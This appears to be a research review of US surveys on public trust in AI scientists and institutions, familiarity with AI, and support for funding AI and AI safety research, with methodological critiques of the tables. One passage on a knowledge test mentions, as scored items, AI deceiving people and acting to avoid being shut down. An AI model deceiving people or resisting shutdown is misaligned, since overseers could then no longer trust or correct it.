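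| Predictor | Climate 2023 | Science 2024 | Science 2025 | AI 2024 | AI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Prudent | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Self-correcting | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Beneficial | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Liberal ideology | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
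| Variance explained | 60.9% | 41.7% | 45.9% | 30.6% | 19.9% |

Credibility, prudence and benefit predicted support for funding AI research in both years. Support was not predicted by ideology in either year, although ideology clearly predicted support for funding climate science and science in general.

The most common complaint about AI science had only a weak link with support for funding. In the unstandardised results for 2025, each extra point on benefit was associated with 0.39 more points on the funding question, and each extra point on prudence with 0.20. If each perception's score is the average of its items, and changing a perception would change support by these amounts, bringing AI scientists level with scientists in general on unintended consequences would raise support by about 0.03 points. Doing the same for personal benefit would raise it by about 0.11. Even these estimates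 are generous, because the model leaves out trust in the federal government, which could make people both rate scientists more favourably and be more willing to see public money spent on them.

### Why the perceptions explain less about AI

In 2025 the model explained less than half as much of the variance for AI as for science in general. One possible reason is that AI had not become a partisan subject. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". A separate web survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not polarised,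 although partisans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

However, the direct effect of ideology is too small to account for the gap. A predictor can add at most the square of its standardised coefficient to the share of variance that the other predictors explain. For ideology, in the 2025 results on science in general, that is 0.25², or about 6% of the variance. The perceptions alone would still explain almost 40%, twice the figure for AI. Politics could also work indirectly. If party leaders and news outlets teach people both to distrust a group of scientists and to oppose its funding, the two attitudes will correlate more strongly. That would fit the high figure for climate science, but the study cannot measure how much of that figure is due to this indirect effect.

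Many people may also have had no firm opinion of AI scientists. In the 2024 figures, 40% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI scientists were competent, compared with 24% for scientists in general. For trustworthiness, the figures were 45% and 27%. When people make up answers on the spot, their answers about scientists often have little to do with their answers about funding, which reduces the variance explained. If a third of respondents answered at random, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers would fall by a third. The variance explained is the square of that correlation, so it would fall to (2/3)² of its former value. This would reduce the 45.9% for science in general to about 20%, the figure for AI.

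A third is a lot, given that the undecided share was only 16 to 18 points higher for AI scientists on those two items. On unintended consequences, fewer people were undecided about AI, at 32% against 40%. The figure for AI also fell by 11 points in a year, although chance could account for some of the fall. If unformed opinions were the whole explanation, it should have risen as more people used the technology.

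A third explanation is that "AI research" includes both building more powerful systems and making them safe. People who think AI scientists are reckless might oppose funding if they take the question to be about building more powerful systems, but support it if they take it to be about studying the dangers. In a sample with many people of both kinds, perceived recklessness would barely predict support for funding, even though it strongly influenced each person's answer.

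If this explanation is right, prudence should be more weakly linked to support for funding AI research than to support for funding science in general. That was the case in 2024, when an extra point on prudence went with 0.15 more points of support for AI research and 0.29 more for science in general, but in 2025 the figure was 0.20 for both. The prudence score also combines views about unintended consequences with views about arrogance and cutting corners, so it could hide opposite effects. The Annenberg surveys used a single question for both kinds of AI research, so they can't show whether people would answer differently about each.

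Unformed opinions and the weaker role of politics probably each explain part of the gap. The ambiguity of the question is the least tested explanation, but it matters most for AI safety research. If it is correct, the published coefficients average two different relationships, and the one for safety research could be negative.

### Populism about science

Some people object more to the influence of experts in general than to particular scientists. Science-related populism is the belief that a scientific elite has taken over decisions that belong to ordinary people, including decisions about what counts as true. In *To Fund or Not to Fund*, Hubner, Della and Hart (2025) measured this belief among 500 Americans using eight statements, such as "We should rely more on common sense and less on scientific studies". They ran the survey in mid-February 2025, when the new Trump administration was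 laying off staff at federal science agencies and trying to cut research spending.

Populism and conservatism both predicted support for cutting federal funding of scientific and medical research, but populism had the larger coefficient (0.61, against 0.32 for conservatism). Populism also more strongly predicted doubt that such research is a good use of taxpayers' money (0.49 against 0.23). Respondents mostly valued the research, and their average answer on whether it was a good use of taxpayers' money was 4.09 out of 5.

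The ranking of the two predictors is less secure than the finding that both matter. Populism and ideology overlapped heavily in the sample, so their effects are hard to separate. Hubner and colleagues recentred both measures on their averages to address this, but recentring doesn't change how strongly two different variables overlap. The respondents also came from an opt-in online panel, and more than half had a bachelor's degree or higher. Hubner and colleagues note that people with less education often hold populist beliefs, so the sample may have missed some of the people most relevant to the question.

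The measure of populism also partly measures distrust of scientists. One of its eight statements is that scientists are "only after their own advantage", which is close to the Annenberg item about cutting corners to get grants. Anyone who agrees with it already has a reason not to fund scientists. In the University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn't have to be partisan* (2026), Hubner says populism may be easier to change than ideology if scientists show ordinary people what research does for them. That is plausible, but the study had no experiment to test it.

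Greater trust might not bring more funding. When NORC, a survey research organisation, repeated some older questions about science in September 2025, it found that trust in scientific inquiry had risen modestly but support for federally funded research without immediate benefits had fallen. Something else may have lowered support even as trust raised it. Still, the result is a bad sign for AI safety research, whose main benefit is often preventing accidents.

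### Would distrust of AI scientists help or hurt safety research?

Distrust of AI scientists could easily reduce support for funding safety research. Safety researchers are AI scientists too, and some work for the companies that build the systems. A taxpayer who thinks AI scientists are dishonest has little reason to believe the results of their safety tests. The Annenberg coefficients are consistent with this, since people who found AI scientists less credible were less willing to fund AI research.

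The people most worried about AI scientists could also be the keenest to fund someone else to check their work. In 2024, 59% of Americans surveyed thought AI science created unintended consequences, and preventing such consequences is a large part of the purpose of safety research. Populists might feel the same way about AI companies, or they might see safety researchers as one more set of experts.

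Doubts about AI scientists' competence should reduce support for safety research, because people would expect the work to fail, but doubts about their motives could increase it, provided that someone independent does the work. In 2024 the public's doubts were mainly about motives, since 49% thought AI scientists competent and only 28% thought them trustworthy. The Annenberg model can't separate the two effects. It combines competence and trustworthiness in a single credibility score, and the survey questions refer to "scientists working on artificial intelligence" without distinguishing those who build the systems from those who test them.

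## The 2018 US survey: trust in institutions and support for AI

People deciding whether to fund AI safety research may care about the organisation doing it as well as the scientists. In June 2018 YouGov asked 2,000 US adults which institutions they trusted with AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this trust did not predict support for developing AI. The Annenberg surveys came closer to measuring support for safety funding, because they asked about federal money for AI research.

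YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from an online panel and kept the 2,000 who best matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education.

### Whom Americans trusted with AI

Each respondent saw five institutions, chosen at random from a list of 15, and said how much confidence they had in each to develop AI in the public's best interests. They then rated five institutions from a slightly different list on managing the development and use of AI. Scores ran from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal). The averages below are a selection from *Appendix C* of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on the same survey. A dash means the institution was not on that list.

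| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 1.56 | – |
| US military | 1.56 | – |
| Tech companies | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| A non-profit such as OpenAI (then a non-profit) | 1.44 | – |
| An intergovernmental research body such as CERN | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Partnership on AI (companies, academics and civil society groups) | – | 1.35 |
| Google | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| US civilian government | 1.16 | – |
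| US federal government | – | 1.05 |
| United Nations | – | 1.06 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.91 |

About half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the military to develop AI. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. The misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had been in the news that spring, but Facebook had also received low ratings in a pilot survey in July 2017, before that news.

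Among respondents, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. The public may therefore have preferred safety research at a university to the same research at a federal agency, though the survey included no question about this.

### Why the lack of a link was surprising

Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology gave Zhang and Dafoe reason to expect that trust would matter for AI. Most people have to rely on experts to judge the risks of all three technologies. People who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of genetically modified food, while those who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs were more opposed. Americans with less confidence in the leaders of nanotechnology businesses thought nanotechnology was riskier, and consumers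 who distrusted the food industry were more reluctant to buy food made or packaged using nanotechnology.

To look for the same pattern in AI, Zhang and Dafoe sorted the institutions into four types: US government, international, corporate, and others such as universities and non-profits. They ran one regression for trust in institutions to develop AI and one for trust in them to manage it. Both measured support for developing AI as the outcome, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The regressions controlled for demographic characteristics and compared the first three types with the "others" type.

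| Type of institution | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| International | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| US government | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All six coefficients are close to zero, and chance could easily explain them. Zhang and Dafoe call the analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance, though they had registered nearly all their others.

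Low knowledge of AI is one possible reason for the result. If people answered the question about developing AI more or less at random, their answers would have little to do with trust. According to *Appendix B* of the 2019 report, only 36% of those asked thought Google Search used AI, and 28% thought Netflix or Amazon recommendations did. But the answers were not random. With other characteristics held constant, support was 0.30 standard deviations higher among people with computer science or programming experience, and 0.20 higher among Democrats than Republicans. Since the survey detected these differences, it should also have detected a strong effect of trust if there was one.

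Correlated trust measures don't explain the result either. When people who trust companies also tend to trust the government, it is hard to separate the two effects in a regression, and the coefficients become imprecise. But these coefficients are precise: the 95% range for corporate institutions in the first regression is only about −0.08 to 0.04, on a scale that spans four points.

The way the survey measured support for AI may have weakened the link between support and trust in institutions. Just before answering, respondents read about five uses of AI from a list that included blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer. People can support uses such as spam blocking without trusting any institution. In *General attitudes toward AI*, another part of the 2019 report, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. The studies of food asked about products that people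 would eat, so trust in the producer probably mattered more.

### Did the regression include trust?

The published figures suggest a more basic problem: the regressions may not have included anyone's level of trust. Each has 79 degrees of freedom for its predictors, which means it estimated 79 coefficients besides the intercept. The demographic controls account for 19 and the types of institution for three. If the regression also let each demographic difference vary by type, that would add 19 × 3 = 57. The total is then

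19 + 3 + 57 = 79,

which leaves no coefficient for the confidence rating. Another regression in the same paper, on which AI problems people think important, fits this pattern exactly. It has 12 coefficients for the problems instead of three for the types, and 19 + 12 + (19 × 12) = 259, the number it reports.

If this reading is right, the corporate coefficient compares people asked to rate a company with people asked to rate a university or non-profit. The survey software chose the institutions at random, so the two groups should support AI equally, and the regression would show no effect even if everyone who trusted tech companies supported AI and everyone else opposed it.

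The number of coefficients doesn't prove this, because the three terms could include confidence ratings in some form. But the reference group is "others", which suggests that the terms only identify the type of institution. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) say in *Appendix A* that their data and code are public, so another researcher could check. For now, the survey is good evidence about whom Americans trusted in 2018, but very weak evidence that trust is unrelated to support for AI.

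### Trust and support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did compare people's trust ratings with their policy views, using a later survey. This was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, given to 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. Respondents were recruited from online panels to match census figures.

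There were two outcomes, each an average of three questions. Support for slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. Support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The predictors were:

- **Trust in government:** trust in governments as a part of AI systems, and two questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
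- **Trust in companies:** trust in companies as a part of AI systems, whether developers put safety over profits, and whether they can control the AI they create.
- **Trust in AI:** trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.
- **Perceived risk:** whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations.

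The table gives standardised coefficients. All the models control for demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slowing, trust only | Bans, trust only | Slowing, with risk added | Bans, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
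| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of both outcomes. With everything else in the model held constant, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of restrictions, while trust in companies and in AI mostly went with less support. The exception was a small positive association (0.05) between trust in companies and support for bans, which could be due to chance.

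Adding perceived risk to the model halved the coefficient for trust in companies on support for slowing AI. Trust in companies may reduce support for a slowdown partly by making AI seem less dangerous, which would make perceived risk a mediator. But people may also have come to fear AI for other reasons and then stopped trusting the companies that build it. Bullock and colleagues say their data can't establish causes.

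The belief that government action would work seems to explain a large part of the result for government. People who think governments can enforce rules on AI have a reason to favour such rules, even if they dislike the government. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust itself, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

Even the 0.09 needs care. Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were *less* supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trusted companies were less supportive of slowing AI (−0.41). With just these two kinds of trust in a regression, the coefficient for government would be

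(−0.28 − (−0.41 × 0.68)) / (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.

Among people who trusted companies equally, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for a slowdown. The association turns positive only when the regression also controls for trust in AI. If trust does affect support, a general rise in trust could easily reduce support for restrictions, because trust in companies and in AI would rise along with trust in government.

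Both outcomes also differ from support for funding safety research. A person who wants AI banned might see safety research as a favour to the industry, and a person who wants AI to advance quickly might welcome research that prevents accidents without slowing development.

### How trust can push both ways

Support for safety research probably depends on how dangerous people think AI is and on how much they expect the research to help. Trust in companies can affect both. Someone who trusts AI companies may think the companies will make their products safe without extra funding, but may also expect them to do good research if they are funded.

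Suppose a voter thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and expects a company's safety research to remove a fifth of that risk, or 2 percentage points. If she came to trust the company, she might lower her estimate of the risk to 4% and expect the research to remove half of it, which is also 2 points. The two effects of trust would cancel out, and a survey of voters like her would find no association between trust and support for the research.

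The balance changes if a public agency does the research. Trusting the companies would still lower the voter's estimate of the risk to 4%, but it wouldn't improve her opinion of the agency's work. If she expects the agency to remove a fifth of the risk, its research is now worth only 0.8 percentage points. Trusting the agency could make its research worth more. If she still puts the risk at 10% but expects the agency to remove half of it, the research is worth 5 points.

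The AIMS results are consistent in direction with this account, since trust in companies was associated with less support for government action and trust in government with more. But trust in an agency could also reduce support for funding it, because people who think the agency has AI under control may see no need to give it more money.

### Who should run powerful AI

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, including 48% who gave it a 10.

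People agreed much less about who should be in charge. Respondents were asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the respondents who chose something else, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership.

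Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could just as well mean that a respondent trusted none of the listed institutions, which would be worse for anyone seeking public funding. The question also combines two roles. Someone might want private firms to operate AI and the government to inspect it, but could pick only one institution.

The importance people gave to monitoring predicted whom they chose. With each extra point on the 10-point scale, the odds of being chosen over "none of the above" were 23% higher for a multinational partnership, 12% higher for the US government, and 9% lower for private firms. The odds of choosing the government over private firms were about 2.8 times as high for someone who rated monitoring 10 as for someone who rated it 5.

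If the people who care most about monitoring are also the most likely to want safety research, they would probably prefer not to leave that research to companies alone. The Alignment Project has both public and private backers, so it resembles the partnerships that respondents liked. However, respondents were choosing who should run powerful AI, and they may care less about who pays researchers to study it.

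### General trust and willingness to take risks

The daily tracker run by the sociologist Jason Jones measures trust in people, not trust in institutions. It includes a standard question on whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". On a scale from −3 to 3, average support for further AI development was 1.11 among those who said most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who chose the second answer. The gap is small, and both groups were in favour on average. Jones suggests that trust in institutions might be a better predictor.

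Willingness to take risks was a much stronger predictor. Respondents rated theirs from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with 0.20 points more support for AI development. That is about the same as the difference between trusting and careful people, and it adds up to about 2 points across the whole risk scale. This relationship could reverse if the tracker asked about funding for safety research, which cautious people may favour.

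Support for AI development has also fallen, from an average of 0.99 over the tracker's first 30 daily estimates, in spring 2024, to 0.46 over the last 30, up to the end of May 2026. Jones estimates that it rose until about April 2025 and then began to decline. The respondents come from Prolific, an opt-in panel, so the trend is more informative than the level.

### Party and confidence in the government

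Since December 2024, the month after the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans in the tracker have been more supportive of AI development than Democrats. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party is in power. The 2018 survey is a counterexample, because Democrats were more supportive even though Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress.

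The idea fits confidence in regulation better. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a February 2026 survey with one from 2024. The table shows the share of US adults with little or no confidence in each institution. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
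|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubts about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans. The change of president between the surveys is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the full one, because the parties also moved apart in their doubts about companies. Most of this is not visible in the overall figures, where doubts about the government rose by only 5 points and doubts about companies stayed the same.

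If confidence in the government makes people more willing to fund a federal safety agency, Republicans should have become more willing and Democrats less. The AI Policy Institute's polls fit the prediction about Republicans, who were more supportive of authorising the federal AI testing office in 2026 than in 2025, though the two polls are not closely comparable.

The shift also limits what the AIMS results can show about the present. In 2023, trusting the government to regulate AI meant trusting a Democratic administration. The current administration is Republican and has promised not to stifle the industry, so trust in the government might no longer be correlated with support for slowing AI.

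## Familiarity with AI: surveys of knowledge and use

People who know little about AI have to trust others' judgement of it, while those who have read about it or used it can rely partly on their own. This difference might affect how much they support AI or want money spent on making it safe. Surveys of familiarity often get different results depending on whether they measure having heard of AI, knowing about it or having used it.

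### The familiarity hypothesis

In the 2000s, researchers disagreed about how the public would react to nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. According to the familiarity hypothesis, support would grow as people learned more about it. Polls seemed to support this hypothesis. Few people claimed to know much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

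Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, tested whether learning about nanotechnology makes people like it. In their experiment with 1,862 people, some read balanced information about risks and benefits, and others read nothing. The readers divided according to their values rather than becoming more favourable overall. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that readers with pro-commerce values tended to see more benefit than risk, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental harm, saw more risk.

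The experiment suggests that a confounder produced the pattern in the polls. People with pro-commerce values were more likely to know about nanotechnology and also more likely to approve of it. Suppose, for example, that a town has 500 technology enthusiasts and 500 other people. Among the enthusiasts, 60% have read about nanotechnology and 80% support it. Among the others, 20% have read about it and 40% support it. Within each group, people who have read about it are no more likely to support it than people who haven't. A poll of the whole town would still find 70% support among readers and 53% among everyone else, even though reading changed nobody's mind.

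This is a good reason to doubt that information alone would raise support for AI or AI safety research, but a weaker reason to doubt that experience affects support. Few people knowingly use nanotechnology, whereas anyone can try a chatbot, and using one for months could change a person's opinion more than reading a page of text.

### Trust first, knowledge last

Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, compared knowledge with three other explanations of what people think of AI: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat, and media use. They surveyed 981 US adults, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. The outcome was how positive or negative people's opinions of AI were, not their views on funding.

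Li and colleagues analysed the answers in two ways. The first was linear regression, which in its basic form gives each predictor a single slope. If the slope for knowledge is 0.1, each extra point of knowledge goes with 0.1 more points of approval for everybody. A single slope can hide differences between groups. If knowledge made people who trust AI companies more positive and people who distrust them more negative, the two effects could cancel out, leaving a slope of about zero.

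The second method, a conditional random forest, can pick up such patterns. A computer builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random part of the sample. One tree might separate people who trust AI companies from those who don't, then divide each group by knowledge, and use each resulting group's average opinion as its prediction. The forest averages the predictions of all its trees. "Conditional" usually means that a statistical test chooses each split, so that variables with many possible values aren't chosen too often.

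Researchers typically measure a predictor's importance by shuffling its values among respondents and checking how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling trust raised the average squared error from 1.0 to 1.3, and shuffling knowledge raised it to 1.05, trust would be the more important predictor.

Trust was the strongest predictor of opinions of AI, followed by coping, media use and knowledge. People who trusted AI corporations and science had more positive opinions, as did people who used more social media or liberal mass media. Science literacy predicted more negative opinions, the opposite of what the familiarity hypothesis would suggest.

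Trust had an advantage in this comparison because saying you trust AI companies is close to saying you like AI, so the two answers would go together even if neither affected the other. Science literacy doesn't overlap with the outcome in this way, and it is also different from knowing about AI. The ranking is reasonable evidence that knowledge is a poor guide to what someone thinks of AI, but it doesn't show that building trust would change more minds than teaching people about the technology.

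The finding about coping may be the most relevant to safety research. People who saw AI as a threat had more negative opinions of it, but less so if they scored high on "science efficacy". In research on coping, efficacy generally means believing that people can do something about a threat. Someone who fears AI has a strong reason to fund safety research if they think science can deal with the danger, but may prefer a ban if they think it can't. This is speculation, since the outcome measured was opinion of AI in general, not support for funding.

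### People who use chatbots

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) studied experience with AI directly in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 US adults from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Respondents rated their support for further AI development from 1 to 7 and, on another seven-point scale, their concern about eight possible outcomes, including fake election photos, phone scams and robots caring for the elderly.

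The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were with each predictor, holding the others and demographic characteristics constant.

| Predictor | Support for AI development | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| Trust in science, per point | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate, per point | 0.38 | −0.17 |
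| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI, per point | −0.07 | 0.22 |

The survey question on chatbot use had five answers, from "never" to "daily", but the regression seems to compare users with non-users. The coefficient of 0.86 has the same standard error as the one for being female, which is a yes-or-no variable. If 0.86 were the difference between each answer and the next, daily users would be 3.4 points more supportive than people who had never used a chatbot, which is implausible on a seven-point scale.

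Users were much more supportive of developing AI than non-users, but only slightly less concerned about it. This difference matters because concern probably predicts support for safety research better than enthusiasm does. If more people start using chatbots and the pattern holds, support for developing AI could rise considerably while concern about it barely falls.

The last row of the table, support for the precautionary principle, is the closest to safety research. The principle says that people should understand a technology's dangers before going ahead with it. Finding those dangers takes research, so agreeing with the principle comes close to asking for that research. People who strongly agreed were about 1.3 points more concerned about AI than people who strongly disagreed, but only 0.4 points less supportive of developing it. Wanting scientists to understand the problems first seems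 largely compatible with supporting AI development.

"Trust in science" here means only optimism about what science achieves. Respondents said whether science overcomes almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. A person could trust scientists completely and still expect their inventions to cause trouble.

The difference between users and non-users might have the same explanation as the nanotechnology polls, because people who like technology are more likely to try ChatGPT. Palm and colleagues partly account for this by controlling for trust in science and for belief in Silicon Valley's freedom to innovate. But people who match on both may still differ in how much they like AI, and those who like it more will probably try it first. Giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for a few months would be a much better test.

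### When use and knowledge disagree

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used a 2020 survey of 1,000 US adults to examine how familiarity with AI related to support for four uses of it. The study combined use and knowledge in an index from 0 to 5, then analysed the components separately. Respondents could earn two points for using AI at home and at work, one for recognising that they used algorithms when services such as Netflix made suggestions, and two for correctly answering questions about AI methods.

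Moving from low to high familiarity with AI was associated with a 9% increase in support for self-driving vehicles, 10% for autonomous surgery and 6% for autonomous cyber defence. Familiarity had no clear link to support for autonomous weapons. Within the familiarity index, reported use predicted support for most of the applications, but correct answers to the knowledge questions predicted support for none.

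Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the knowledge questions may have been too difficult, and the scores make this plausible. Of the 1,000 respondents, 648 scored 0 or 1 on the index and only three scored 5. When most scores are this low, the index can't reliably distinguish people who know a little about AI from those who know nothing.

The paper's subtitle says that familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt", but its evidence for contempt is weaker. The hypothesis behind contempt is that people who are used to doing a task themselves will be reluctant to let a machine take over. More than 60% of people who had used ride-sharing apps, and so were used to letting someone else drive, supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who had never used the apps. But people without a driving licence were only slightly more supportive than licence holders (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point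 scale). Only 123 people in the sample had no licence, so chance could explain that difference.

A more recent survey found that people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were more worried about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults and appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things, such as translate correctly, deceive humans or feel genuine emotions. The pollsters scored them out of 16 and rated the knowledge of 24% as high, 61% as moderate and 15% as low.

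The pollsters then described "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks, and asked whether various risks and benefits were good reasons to avoid or pursue it. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Reason | High scorers | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: possible human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
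| For: solving major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| For: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

Low scorers were less likely to accept reasons either for or against development, perhaps because more of them were unsure. High scorers were, on average across the survey's six risks, 25 points more likely than low scorers to see a risk as a good reason against development, but only 8 points more likely, on average across the six benefits, to see a benefit as a good reason for it.

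The test itself may produce part of this result. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and take action to avoid being shut down. Someone who feared AI but knew nothing about it might guess both answers correctly. The test therefore measures worry as well as knowledge, and a version without these two questions would show how much of the result depends on them.

Self-rated knowledge gave nearly the opposite result. Among people who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported developing advanced AI without restrictions, compared with 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers on the test. All three groups gave more support to regulated development, but the views of people who rated their knowledge highly were closer to those of low scorers than high scorers.

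Overconfidence could explain this, since 45% of high scorers said they had only a basic understanding of AI. Careless answers could also explain it. A respondent who clicks the most positive option throughout would claim to be an expert, report daily use, support every approach to development and do badly on the test. Self-rated experts are a small group, so a few such respondents could distort their results.

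Views on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI also varied with knowledge. High scorers most often chose international scientific organisations, while low scorers most often chose the companies building it. If the same preferences applied to safety research, the best-informed people would be the most reluctant to leave that research to those companies.

*What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that experts were more supportive than the public of using AI, but not of regulating it. Palm and colleagues describe these experts as graduate students in computer science or analytics. People who choose those subjects probably already like the technology, which could explain the result as much as their training does.

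### Familiarity and money for AI research

Most of these surveys asked about support for AI or its uses, but *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked about funding. This University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, which found little partisan division over AI, had 2,519 respondents in October 2025. Of these, 61% supported research involving AI, but only 52% supported industry funding for it and 47% supported federal funding. More respondents opposed federal funding (32%) than industry funding (24%).

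The questions covered all kinds of AI research. When respondents picked five principles that should guide AI research and development, safety was among the most popular choices. This suggests that many people who hesitate to fund AI research in general would view AI safety research more favourably, but no question in the survey could confirm this.

In the same survey, familiarity with AI's errors depended on how it was measured. Eom and colleagues found that 47% of respondents had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or produce false statements, and 40% said they knew what this meant. Yet 53% had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real, and 74% knew that a definite answer from AI might still be wrong. A pollster who only asked whether people had heard of hallucinations would class many people with first-hand experience as unfamiliar.

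Eom and colleagues don't break down support for funding by these answers, so education is the nearest substitute. Among people with no more than a high school education, 35% supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 55% of those with a four-year degree. The gap was wider between people with low regard for science as an institution, 32% of whom supported federal funding, and those with high regard, 62% of whom did. This result, which concerns support for funding, is in line with Li and colleagues' ranking of trust above knowledge.

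Neither comparison isolates the effect of one variable. Graduates tend to earn more, and support for federal funding was also higher among people with high incomes. Regard for science includes the belief that science benefits society, which is itself a reason to fund research.

Just hearing about science seems to matter less. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a phone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020. People who came across science news more often were more likely to think AI had been good for society, but the association was small. Together, exposure to science news, trust, demographic characteristics, the economy people lived in and their views of science explained less than a fifth of the variance in this opinion.

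### Familiarity with AI safety

People can use a chatbot every day without knowing that researchers study how to keep AI under control. Familiarity with AI safety is therefore separate from AI use, and the best evidence about it comes from people who build AI systems.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in autumn 2019, all with papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524, 284 answered questions about AI safety. They first read a definition of AI safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They then rated their familiarity with it from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (having worked on it), and said how much more or less priority it should have than it did at the time.

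Of the respondents, 68% wanted safety research to have more priority, 24% wanted about the same and 5% wanted less. In a similar survey in 2016, 47% wanted more. It is hard to know how much opinion changed, because the 2016 survey defined safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. A researcher could easily support making systems "more robust" but have doubts about a field defined as separate from ordinary progress.

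Familiarity with AI was only weakly associated with support for funding AI safety research. Each extra point of familiarity went with 0.100 more points of support on a scale from −2 to 2 (standard error 0.049). With controls for gender, workplace and location, the estimate was 0.086 (standard error 0.047). The range within about two standard errors of that estimate runs from just below zero to 0.18, so there may be no association, or one about twice as large as estimated.

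Without the controls, the model predicts a score of 0.71 for a researcher who had never heard of AI safety and 1.11 for one who had worked on it. Most of that support was therefore present even without familiarity. The definition may have raised support, since few engineers would object to trustworthy systems. The extra support among safety researchers could come from what they had learned, from self-interest, or from the concern that led them into the field.

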